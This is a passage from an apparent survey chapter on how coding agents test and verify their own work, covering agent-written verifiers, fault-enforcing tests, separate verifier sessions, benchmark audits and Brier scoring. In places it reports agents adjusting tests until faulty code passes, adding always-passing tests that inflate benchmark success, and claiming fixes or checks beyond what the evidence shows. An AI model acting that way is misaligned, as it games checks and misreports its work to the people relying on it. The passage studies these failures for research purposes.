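Across the 19 models, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. They did best on tool calls, where the average model accepted 79% of valid solutions, compared with 40% for code changes and 28% for tasks about the state of an environment. Scores also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score in the study, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Each configuration produced its verifiers only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

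The high rejection rates overstate how well the verifiers work, because a verifier that rejects every case of its task, right or wrong, catches all the invalid solutions without distinguishing them from valid ones. In the records of nine models, such verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra runs, about a third of the verifiers rejected every case.

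Yin and colleagues wanted to know why the agent had not exposed such verifiers by trying one correct solution on them. They read the code of 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6 Astra, along with the records of how the agent made them. They picked these cases to explain known failures, so the cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

### Self-tests that confirm an assumption

One of the 16 concerns a bank customer's credit card. The solver has to submit the requested card application and record the reason for closing an account. It may use several tools, including a read-only query of the customer's past disputes. Astra wrote a verifier with a list of allowed tools, to catch solutions that made unrelated changes, but left this query off the list.

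Astra then wrote a valid solution to try on the verifier. The solution didn't use the dispute query, so it could not have revealed the omission. The attempt failed anyway because the agent had used up the 20 environment runs the benchmark allowed. The agent delivered the verifier and acknowledged in its final message that it had not completed the check on a valid solution. All nine valid hidden cases looked up the dispute history, and the verifier rejected each one as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without running it.

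The agent noticed that a check was missing. Delivering the verifier was still reasonable under the benchmark's rules, since an agent that delivers nothing gets no credit on either rate. But the agent put the warning only in its message. The verifier itself returned plain rejections, so a program that used it to grade solutions would not have received the warning. The same thing happened with seven others of the 16 verifiers. In each case, the agent never saw a valid solution pass and said so in its final message.

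When Yin and colleagues raised Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, it used up its 20 runs on many more tasks (77 out of 127 in one harness, up from 4, and 98 in another, up from 21), but its scores barely changed. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks in the first harness, the high-effort agent ran out of runs before it had written the first version of its verifier. Better planning would have left some runs for testing.

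The other eight verifiers were just as wrong, even though the agents did get a valid solution to pass each of them. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The verifier rejected any patch that touched a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the test setup, although Django also keeps ordinary code in files with that name. The agent tested the verifier on its own fix, which changed a file called `query.py`, and worked through technical problems until this fix passed and an incorrect patch and an empty one both failed. All four valid hidden patches changed an `__init__.py` file, so the verifier rejected them.

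Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The tests show that the verifier accepts a solution the agent had in mind, but they don't check whether the conditions the agent added are real requirements. More tests of the same kind would not help, because even a hundred correct fixes in `query.py` would all pass. Tests with bad patches would not help either, because the verifier should reject those anyway, and a rejection looks the same whether it comes from a real requirement or an invented one.

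To expose the mistake, the agent needs a valid solution that differs in something the task leaves open, such as one that puts the fix in another file. Mutation testing could help it find where to look. If the agent deleted the ban on `__init__.py` from its verifier, its three self-tests would probably give the same results. If so, no test depends on the ban, and the agent could check whether the instructions call for it. Yin and colleagues likewise recommend tracing every condition to the instructions and trying variations that the instructions permit, but they have not measured how well this works.

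A verifier that passes its self-test can be worse than one that was never tested. On a task about cancelling bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one verifier in Codex and another in the common harness. The Codex version required the raw text of the tool calls to be valid JSON, a standard data format, although the instructions did not. Its self-test passed because it supplied only the structured version of the calls, not the raw text. In the common harness, a technical fault prevented the self-test from running. On the hidden cases, the tested verifier accepted none of the seven valid solutions, while the untested one accepted all seven. Both rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

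Evidence from outside the agent's own reasoning was more useful. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one verifier for an exchange of earbuds in a simulated shop without being able to run its code, so it predicted the result of the exchange by reasoning and had the verifier compare each solution with that prediction. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. In Claude Code, the same model carried out the exchange in the shop and recorded what happened, and the resulting verifier classified all 17 cases correctly.

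### Checks that follow the code

The verifiers in these cases mostly contain invented requirements, but agents can also take requirements from the program they are meant to check. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 291 tasks from 13 Python code bases. In each task, an agent receives one written requirement and a program said to implement it, and writes checks and the inputs to run them on. The agent is told to follow the requirement rather than the program. Its checks count as faithful if they reject a version that violates the requirement and accept both the correct version and every valid alternative, of which each task has at least one.

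The best agent, GLM-5.3, wrote faithful checks for 62.9% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 61.9%, Claude Opus 5 for 50.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 45.0%. The agents' checks missed the violation on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a valid program on 15% to 27%. Poor inputs were not the main reason for the missed violations. When the researchers substituted inputs known to expose the violation, the checks by Opus 5 and DeepSeek still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before.

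In all of those tasks, the program the agent saw was correct. Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of them with the violating version instead, without telling the agents. The share of faithful checks fell from 65% to 46% for Sol and from 52% to 21% for Opus 5, with similar drops for the other two. When its checks rejected the program, an agent had to decide whether the program or the checks were wrong, and each agent nearly always made the same choice. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 blamed their checks, and the share of violations they detected fell from 66% to 33% for Opus 5 and from 75% to 44% for GLM-5.3. Sol and DeepSeek blamed the program and detected almost as many violations as before. But they also put requirements of their own into their checks, and they rejected the correct version on 29% and 41% of tasks, up from 4% and 15%. An agent with either habit still needs to go back to the specification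 to find out whether the program or the checks are wrong.

If an agent adjusts its tests until they agree with a faulty program, the tests will pass with the fault and fail without it, as the mistaken shipping test for a $50 order does. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such tests fault-enforcing. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the library's own tests missed but that a model could catch when also shown the correct code. Then they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each faulty version and had it write a test.

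One of the faults inverts a check in a SciPy function for whether the caller has left out an optimizer, so calling the function with default settings raises an error. Haiku wrote a test that requires the error. The test met the procedure's only requirements, which were to pass and to cover the new lines, though a person might have wondered why anyone would want a function to fail with its default settings. In each library, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind.

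The researchers ran each test on the faulty and the correct version:

| Kind of test | Faulty version | Correct version | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The study kept tests that still failed after six attempts, but ordinary test-writing tools discard such tests or rewrite them until they pass. This removes every fault-revealing test, since those tests fail on the code being tested. Among the tests an ordinary tool would have accepted, 21% were fault-enforcing in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and the rest were weak. A coding agent that keeps editing its tests until they pass also removes the ones that reveal faults.

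When Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and these tests forward through later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the tests still protected their fault at the end. The libraries' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of SciPy cases, but in only 6% of Qiskit cases and 8% of pandas cases. The faults were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so stronger agents may do better. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a similar effect in work by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, where the share of faults that generated tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when the model wrote the tests from faulty code.

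### What agents' self-tests look like during repairs

When agents repair real software, much of their testing has no written oracle. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* analyses how six models worked on the 500 bug reports and other requests in SWE-bench Verified. The test files the models wrote contained far more print statements than assertions that check a value. On the tasks it solved using test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions. When an agent prints a value, it has to decide whether the value looks right after seeing it, with no record of what it expected beforehand.

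Models that wrote more tests did not solve more problems. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking created test files on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Such a comparison mixes the value of testing with the abilities of the models, so the researchers also changed the prompts. They told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
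|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on nearly every task and produced 20% more output, but it solved the same number of problems as it did without the instruction, because it solved 27 it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Kimi read about half as much text per task when it wrote no test files.

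This result does not show that self-tests are worthless. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to six percentage points for Kimi. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or experiment on the command line. The study also measured whether the repairs were correct, not whether the agents knew which ones were. Still, a new test file from one of these agents was at most weak evidence that its repair was better than it would have been without the file.

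### A separate verifier

Organizations that build critical software have long required someone other than the developer to verify it. This is easy to arrange with agents, since a new session of the same model remembers nothing of the first. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested whether it helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications and tested them itself. Other sessions, which could not see the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote their own tests. Some of these verifiers saw only the specification, some also saw the program, and some saw the specification first and the program later. Those that saw the program also received up to six mutants that their tests had failed to kill. A last group also worked in two stages, with the specification first and the program later, but used GPT-5.5 instead of Sonnet.

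To compare the test suites, Sion and April used 46 seeded faults, each a small edit to a correct version of one of the services. They wrote one service themselves and had models from Mistral and Alibaba write the other two. With five runs per service, the suites caught these shares of the faults:

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All | False oracles |
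|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| New session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| New session, specification and program | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| New session, specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| The same two stages with GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

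The last column gives the share of tests with a false oracle, which are tests that reject correct behaviour. Sion and April had registered two comparisons in advance. In the first, the two-stage Sonnet verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, detected one less often, and tied on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). In the second, it detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did and none less often. Using a verifier from another provider therefore did not improve detection, but with only one model from each provider, it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 was unsuited to the job or whether changing provider gives no advantage.

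Two of the seeded faults that made the difference tied data to the login session, although the specification ties it to the user. One affected the key that the payment service accepts with each request so that a customer who sends the same request twice is not charged twice. The other affected the markers for paging through a list of documents. The builder had programmed both correctly in every run but tested neither, and its tests missed the two faults in all ten chances. The two-stage verifier caught them in six of those chances.

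All 15 of the builder's programs passed the hidden tests, so although its own tests were incomplete, they did not share a misreading with the code. The study therefore does not show whether a new session would have noticed a misreading. The comparison also favours the verifiers, because they received an additional testing session and those that saw the program also received surviving mutants, while the builder got neither. Mutants cannot explain the advantage of the verifier that saw only the specification, but the extra effort might. Nearly all the evidence comes from a dozen faults in two small services, since every group using Sonnet caught the same 14 of 15 faults in the third.

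Even a few false oracles cause trouble if any failing test can block a release. At a rate of 0.7%, a suite of 100 tests has an even chance of containing at least one, assuming they occur independently. Under this rule, the two-stage verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Many of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' own software, which called every test without arguments and so crashed those that needed them. Fixing the bug reduced the count to eight.

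Before anyone noticed the defect, the software sent the crashes to the builder as evidence of bugs. The bad tests did not make any of the builder's programs incorrect. In one run the builder replied that the tests had failed because they "were called without their arguments", and it did not change its code. It recognized that a failing check was not evidence about its program, a judgment the agents in SpecGuardBench seldom made case by case.

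### Why separate authors fail together

The value of another verifier depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the builder's. In the earlier Bayes example, 60% of wrong programs passed the weak suite, and a pass raised the probability of correctness only to 0.62. If a second suite of the same quality missed faults independently of the first, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of wrong programs would pass both, and passing both would raise the probability to 0.73. If the second suite missed exactly the same faults as the first, the probability would stay at about 0.62, however many such suites the program passed.

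In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson examined this overlap in people. Engineers were then building critical systems out of two or more separately written programs. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. A disagreement is a useful reason to stop, but this arrangement gives no warning if both programs make the same mistake. Engineers assumed this would be very rare. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one in a million.

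Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss it. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and the others gave the right result more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary conditions. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. In a later paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded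 that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce such shared faults.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the programs produced, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these were run on a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. The same few bugs appeared in programs written by different agents and in different languages, and many of these bugs occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

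Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. A second or third opinion can therefore remove many individual slips, but it helps less when the specification is misleading. If two agents both guess that a customer who pays $45 after using a coupon still gets free shipping, their agreement is not evidence that the shop intended this.

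A separate verifier can sometimes find such a gap in the specification without being able to fill it. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in their documents service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier that saw only the specification asked about the empty key in three of five runs, and the two-stage Sonnet verifier asked in all five. The builder never asked, nor did the verifier that had the program from the start. A program already contains some answer to the question, which may make the question easier to overlook. But GPT-5.5 also began with the specification alone and never asked about the empty key, so reading the specification first was not enough.

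## Whether models can find what a test suite misses

Sion and April's verifiers improved on the builder's tests by writing their own. An agent deciding whether to trust a passing suite has the related task of working out what the existing tests would miss. Researchers have had agents search for wrong programs that official tests accepted, write faults that a given suite would not catch, and review a public benchmark's tests.

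### Wrong programs that official tests accepted

Programming contest sites such as AtCoder run each submitted program on hidden tests and accept it if it passes them all. Datasets for training and grading language models often treat these verdicts as correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked them for 106 AtCoder problems. For each problem, a coding agent received the statement and one accepted solution by a human contestant, and produced up to 50 inputs meant to break faulty programs. It saw neither the official tests nor the programs being checked. The researchers then ran its inputs on 20,375 accepted submissions.

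A program that gives an unexpected output is not necessarily wrong, because the input may break the problem's rules or the expected output may be mistaken. Xie and colleagues therefore confirmed each finding in several steps. They ran eight accepted solutions on the same input and took the majority's answer as the expected output. A validator, which a language model had written from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was legal. They also polled 80 accepted submissions and dropped the finding if most of them agreed with the suspect program. Brute-force programs, which are slow but simple, settled the remaining disputes. For OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, the count went as follows:

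| Step | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Failed on Codex's inputs after passing the official tests | 746 |
| Official tests did stop them, for running too slowly | −10 |
| Failure did not recur | −7 |
| Most other accepted programs agreed with the suspect | −125 |
| Output differed only by rounding | −15 |
| Confirmed as wrong | 589 |

The wider poll overturned 125 findings, so even a majority of eight accepted solutions can be wrong. Of those 125, 123 came from a single problem. The 589 confirmed cases make up 2.9% of the sample and come from 74 of the 106 problems.

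The researchers repeated the audit with four other agents, and each produced between 514 and 597 confirmed findings. The five lists together contain 906 different submissions. One researcher reviewed 203 of these by hand and overturned none. The validators removed another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. Without the validators, more than half of the programs the agents reported would have been of this kind.

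The agents' tests were no better than the official ones overall. On 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors, the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and randomly generated inputs caught 82.7%. The official tests caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's suites missed, though Codex's suites also caught some that the official tests missed.

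This audit shows that agents can produce the evidence that a suite is inadequate, but the agents did not judge the official tests because they never saw them. The researchers found the gaps by running thousands of existing programs. An agent at work has only its own program and usually has no reference solution. Xie and colleagues could still have confirmed 92.5% of the 589 cases with one reference solution instead of eight, and all of them with three. They give no figure for working without a reference solution, and they note that nobody has yet extended the method to tasks that come with only a specification.

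An agent could try to replace the missing reference with solutions written by other models. In a second experiment, on 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, the researchers compared the outputs of model-written solutions with the answer that accepted human solutions agreed on. On 15 of 1,795 inputs, more models gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one. In the AtCoder audit, a model-written program meant to recheck the findings contained the same misreading of one problem as the faulty submissions, and only a brute-force search exposed the mistake. Such cases were rare, but contest problems have unusually precise statements, so shared misreadings are probably more common when the specification is a sentence in a bug report.

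Being able to run code also seems to help. On 19 of the Codeforces problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90% of 62 faulty programs when it worked as an agent and 67% when it had to write its test inputs in a single reply. The two setups differed in prompts and amount of computation too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

### Faults written to slip past a known suite

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* tests more directly whether a model can use a suite's contents to find its gaps. Five models received short Python problems, each with a correct solution and its usual tests. HumanEval problems had about eight tests each, and MBPP problems had three. Without running anything, the model had to plant one subtle fault that those tests would miss. In a second condition, it did the same without seeing the tests. A fault counted as a success if the faulty code passed the original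 tests but failed at least one test in a far larger suite that the model never saw.

| Model | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
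| GPT 4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

The gap between the two conditions measures how much a model gains from reading the tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on HumanEval, it is about 76 percentage points. The tests caught 143 of its 164 faults when they were hidden from it, but only four when it could read them. In the latter condition, seven other programs failed to run properly and the remaining 153 passed every test, which was the aim. Gemini was therefore very good at working out what these tests would do without running them.

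But Gemini chose the faults itself, and it needed only one per problem that it was sure about. An agent judging its own suite also has to consider faults it did not choose, including ones it has already made without noticing. The prompt also told the models that the tests had a blind spot, and with three to eight tests per problem there nearly always was one. Because the experiment included no suites known to be adequate, it can't show whether a model would recognize an adequate suite or claim to find a gap in any suite.

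Trial and error can make up for much of what a model loses by not seeing the tests. In a further run, the researchers told Gemini which input had exposed its fault and let it try up to twice more. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5% with the tests hidden, and from 87.8% to 98.2% with the tests shown. A coding agent can usually run its own tests, so it can search for gaps this way even if it reads tests poorly.

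Another 65 of Gemini's single-attempt faults passed even the larger suites. One of the researchers examined them by hand and classified 49 as real faults. For example, one HumanEval problem asks how often a substring occurs in a text, and neither suite tests an empty substring. Nine of the programs were equivalent to the original. For the remaining seven, the problem statement did not determine the right behaviour. One of these problems asks for a function that merges three dictionaries (tables that link keys to values) but doesn't specify which value to keep if two share a key. Like the shop's coupon question, this needs a decision before anyone can write a correct test.

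Ordinary development has no larger suite to confirm that a surviving fault matters, so the researchers recommend treating survivors as suggestions for new tests. The models also started from a correct program, whereas an agent that starts from its own faulty program may plant a "fault" that corrects it, as mutant 4 did for the shipping function. The agent can then determine which version is right only by checking the specification.

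### Auditing a benchmark's tasks and tests

Benchmark audits are closer to the everyday problem, because the auditor has to judge real tests against a written request. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade models' changes to real code bases. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, several investigator agents that could access the code and run tests examined each task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

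The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the true share at about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The reviewers found four main defects:

- Some tests are too strict and enforce details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work.
- Some instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
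- Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Some instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.

The agents and the engineers differed most over tests that cover too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents' review applied it to 4.1% (about 30). The agents were thus weakest at recognizing the defect that matters most to an agent with a passing suite. This may be because reviewers can see when an overly strict test fails good solutions, whereas a weak test produces only passes. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the audit doesn't show how many defects those tasks contain.

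Flagging the right task is also easier than finding what is wrong with it. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers' judgements matched the agents' defect categories in 74% of cases. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a larger discrepancy in Task Verification Bench, which grades auditors against defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection overstates the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points. An agent that said "these tests may be inadequate" about every task would score well by that measure without identifying any specific defect.

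Running wrong solutions against weak tests makes them easier to expose. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, some to reach untested code and others to reject plausible but wrong patches. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of those patches, or 19.8%, although any new test that is too strict would inflate that figure.

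Such reviews can be inexpensive. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models cross-check the instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15 in total.

Models can also review tests that agents have just written. In *TensorBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks on a numerical computing framework, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 checked every run for new tests that would pass whatever the program did. They found such tests in 25.5% of the cases they assessed for Qwen3 and 17.9% for Gemini 3.1, while five other agents had low rates of this and similar shortcuts. The benchmark has no hidden tests, so a test that always passes can help a run count as a success.

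An agent can often detect an empty test without any such judgement by running it on the code from before the change. If the test already passes there, its pass is not evidence that the change works. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined five scripts with this flaw, which agents had written to check their own repairs. The scripts replaced parts of the real software with simulations, and passed on both the original faulty code and the correct fix. In two of the five cases, the agent submitted its repair after the simulation succeeded.

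### A test that passes because of the wrong operation

A test that fails before a repair and passes after it may still not show that the repair is right. Gao's clearest example comes from the web framework Django, whose command-line tools print through a wrapper around an output stream. Streams often hold text and deliver it in batches, and calling `flush()` is supposed to deliver it at once. Django's wrapper did not pass the `flush()` call on to the stream, so a message such as "Working..." could appear late. The task was to make `flush()` work when called on the wrapper.

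In simplified form, the official test for this bug does the following:

```
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
# pass if the stream's own flush has run at least once
```

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, changed the wrapper's `write()` to flush the stream after every write but left `flush()` unchanged. The test still passed because both writes had flushed the stream. Qwen produced the same patch in both runs and reported the bug as fixed each time. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, made `flush()` pass the call on, as Django's developers had done.

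Gao traced where each flush came from and ran two further checks. One cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, and the other used an output object that can write but has no flush function:

| Version | Official test | Explicit `flush()` reaches the stream | Works if the stream cannot flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | no | yes |
| Django's fix | passes | yes | yes |
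| Qwen's patch | passes | no | no |
| Devstral's patch | passes | yes | yes |

Qwen's patch did not provide the requested operation and broke something that had worked before. Yet the official tests gave the same results for both models' patches, failing before the change and passing after it. An agent that looked only at those results could not tell a good patch from a bad one, which makes this a case of underdetermined verification in a real code base.

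The agent could have noticed the problem by asking whether the test would fail if `flush()` did nothing. In its own patch, `flush()` still did nothing useful, and the test passed. Clearing the record immediately before the explicit call and checking it immediately afterwards would fix the test, because only that call could then make it pass.

The official test is weak even for correct patches. Gao expected Django's fix to cause one flush during the test but observed two. When Gao removed the test's explicit `flush()` line, which the test was meant to examine, it still passed with Django's fix. The second flush apparently came from Python's clean-up, which closes an output object when the program no longer needs it.

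In another of Gao's cases, a repair by Devstral introduced an undefined name into the function that Django uses to start commands. The test runner relies on the same function, so it crashed before running either of the two requested test suites. The agent still claimed a fix, although it was only justified in reporting that the result was unknown.

In a separate experiment, Gao tested whether two models interpret records of test runs correctly, using 16 checks. Each model answered four times per check, once for each combination of a complete or missing record and a present or missing problem description, for a total of 128 answers. Each answer was supposed to state what had happened, give a verdict and claim no more than the record supported.

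| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, facts and scope | 95 |
| Correct verdict, but wrong facts | 16 |
| Correct verdict and facts, but too broad a claim | 11 |
| No usable verdict | 6 |

All 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, so a grader who checked only verdicts would have found no mistakes. But 27 of those answers included a false account of the evidence or a claim that went beyond it. A user who reads such an answer could conclude that the agent had checked more than it had.

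An earlier experiment by Gao showed the opposite mistake. In one condition, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it abstained even though the facts it had reported were enough for a verdict.

These results come from very little material. The flush repair is a single bug, and the 16 checks come from only nine groups of related tasks. The two repair models have 24 and 30 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems are thought to have. Gao does not estimate how often such errors occur, and stronger models may make fewer. But any agent that saw only the flush test pass would have the same incomplete evidence, whatever model it used.

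### Scoring forecasts of test adequacy

Asking the model for forecasts would measure this kind of judgement more directly. An evaluator prepares mutants that the model did not see when it wrote its tests. The model reads each mutant and, without running the tests, states the probability that they will catch it. The evaluator then runs the tests and compares the results with the forecasts.

A common measure for such comparisons is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

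Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the tests catch mutant i, and oᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The four non-equivalent mutants of the shipping function can serve as an example. The original tests catch the first three and miss the fourth, which differs only at exactly $50. Suppose three models make these forecasts:

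| Mutant | Caught? | Discerning model | Uniform model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `>` becomes `<` | yes | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2: `return 0` becomes `return 1` | yes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3: `return 5` becomes `return 6` | yes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4: `>` becomes `>=` | no | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | | 0.016 | 0.188 | 0.228 |

The discerning model's score, for example, is

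(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20²) / 4 = 0.0625 / 4 ≈ 0.016

The uniform model predicts that the tests will catch 75% of the mutants, and they do, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on this set. But the forecasts have no discrimination, because they don't separate the mutant that survives from the ones the tests catch. An agent with these forecasts would know that its suite has a gap but not where to look. The discerning model's forecasts would show the agent that the missing test is at $50.

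A model also can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its belief. If it believes that the tests will catch a mutant with probability r and reports p, it expects a score of

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − r), so the expected score is lowest when p equals r. This makes the Brier score suitable for training as well as evaluation. Here it scores the agent's forecasts of whether mutants will be caught, which are separate from a forecast of its own success. A model could be almost certain that its shipping function is right and still give mutant 4 a low probability of being caught.

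No published study appears to have applied the Brier score to a language model's forecasts about mutants. The nearest work is predictive mutation testing, which trains a model to predict which mutants a suite will catch without running the tests. Early results looked good because the data included many easy cases. Aghamohammadi and Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2020), in *The Threat to the Validity of Predictive Mutation Testing*, re-examined data from 654 Java projects and found that the tests never executed 62% of the mutants. Those mutants are certain to survive, and a coverage tool can identify them. Without them, the typical AUC (or AUROC) fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The predictions had therefore been useful mainly for finding code that the tests never reached.

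Later systems leave such mutants out. *Contextual Predictive Mutation Testing* (Jain, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes MutationBERT, a small language model trained on the text of the mutated function and the test. One example in the paper is a function that returns the next hour. It checks whether the current hour is not equal to the last hour of the day, and a mutant changes "not equal to" to "greater than". The only test starts at 23:00, where both conditions are false, so it misses the fault, which a test at any other hour would catch.

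MutationBERT identified surviving mutants with an F1 of 0.79 in projects it had trained on and 0.58 in an unfamiliar project. The researchers examined 100 of its errors and concluded that in 71 of them even a person would have needed more context, most often the code of a helper function that the test called. A coding agent could open the relevant file to find such code.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WITNESS*, compared several of these systems in 128 experiments on six Java projects. MutationBERT did much worse than in its original evaluation, with an average F1 of 0.32 on unfamiliar projects. It was also sometimes slower than simply running the tests. Their own system, which uses simpler statistical models, had these average results:

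| Mutants to predict | F1 for surviving mutants | Error in predicted mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Same version of the project | 0.69 | 3.9 points |
| Later version of the project | 0.73 | 4.2 points |
| Different project | 0.39 | 7.7 points |

On a different project, the system estimated the overall mutation score to within about eight points, but it found only 42% of the survivors, and the tests caught 62% of the mutants it predicted would survive. Like the uniform model in the shipping example, it was fairly good at predicting how many faults the tests would miss but poor at predicting which ones. These systems are not general language models, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current agent would do. But the results suggest that an evaluation should report discrimination separately and leave out mutants that no test reaches.

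Both studies scored yes-or-no predictions. MutationBERT produces probabilities, but Jain and colleagues counted a mutant as caught whenever the probability for at least one test exceeded 0.25. An agent deciding whether to write another test or report a result needs the probabilities themselves.

A model that forecasts well for mutants might not do so for real mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found a strong link between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs, but they compared the averages of different models, whereas a forecast concerns one suite and one fault. An evaluator could therefore also include wrong programs that people or agents have written. Xie and colleagues' 906 submissions, which the official tests missed, would be suitable if mixed with wrong submissions that the tests caught.

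Forecasts mainly measure judgement. When an agent has a mutant and can run its tests, it should run them, as Rahman and colleagues did when they forced each decision in a program to go the other way. But it cannot run its tests against every mistake it might have made, so it still needs some idea of which ones they are likely to miss.

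## Predicting success compared with judging the evidence

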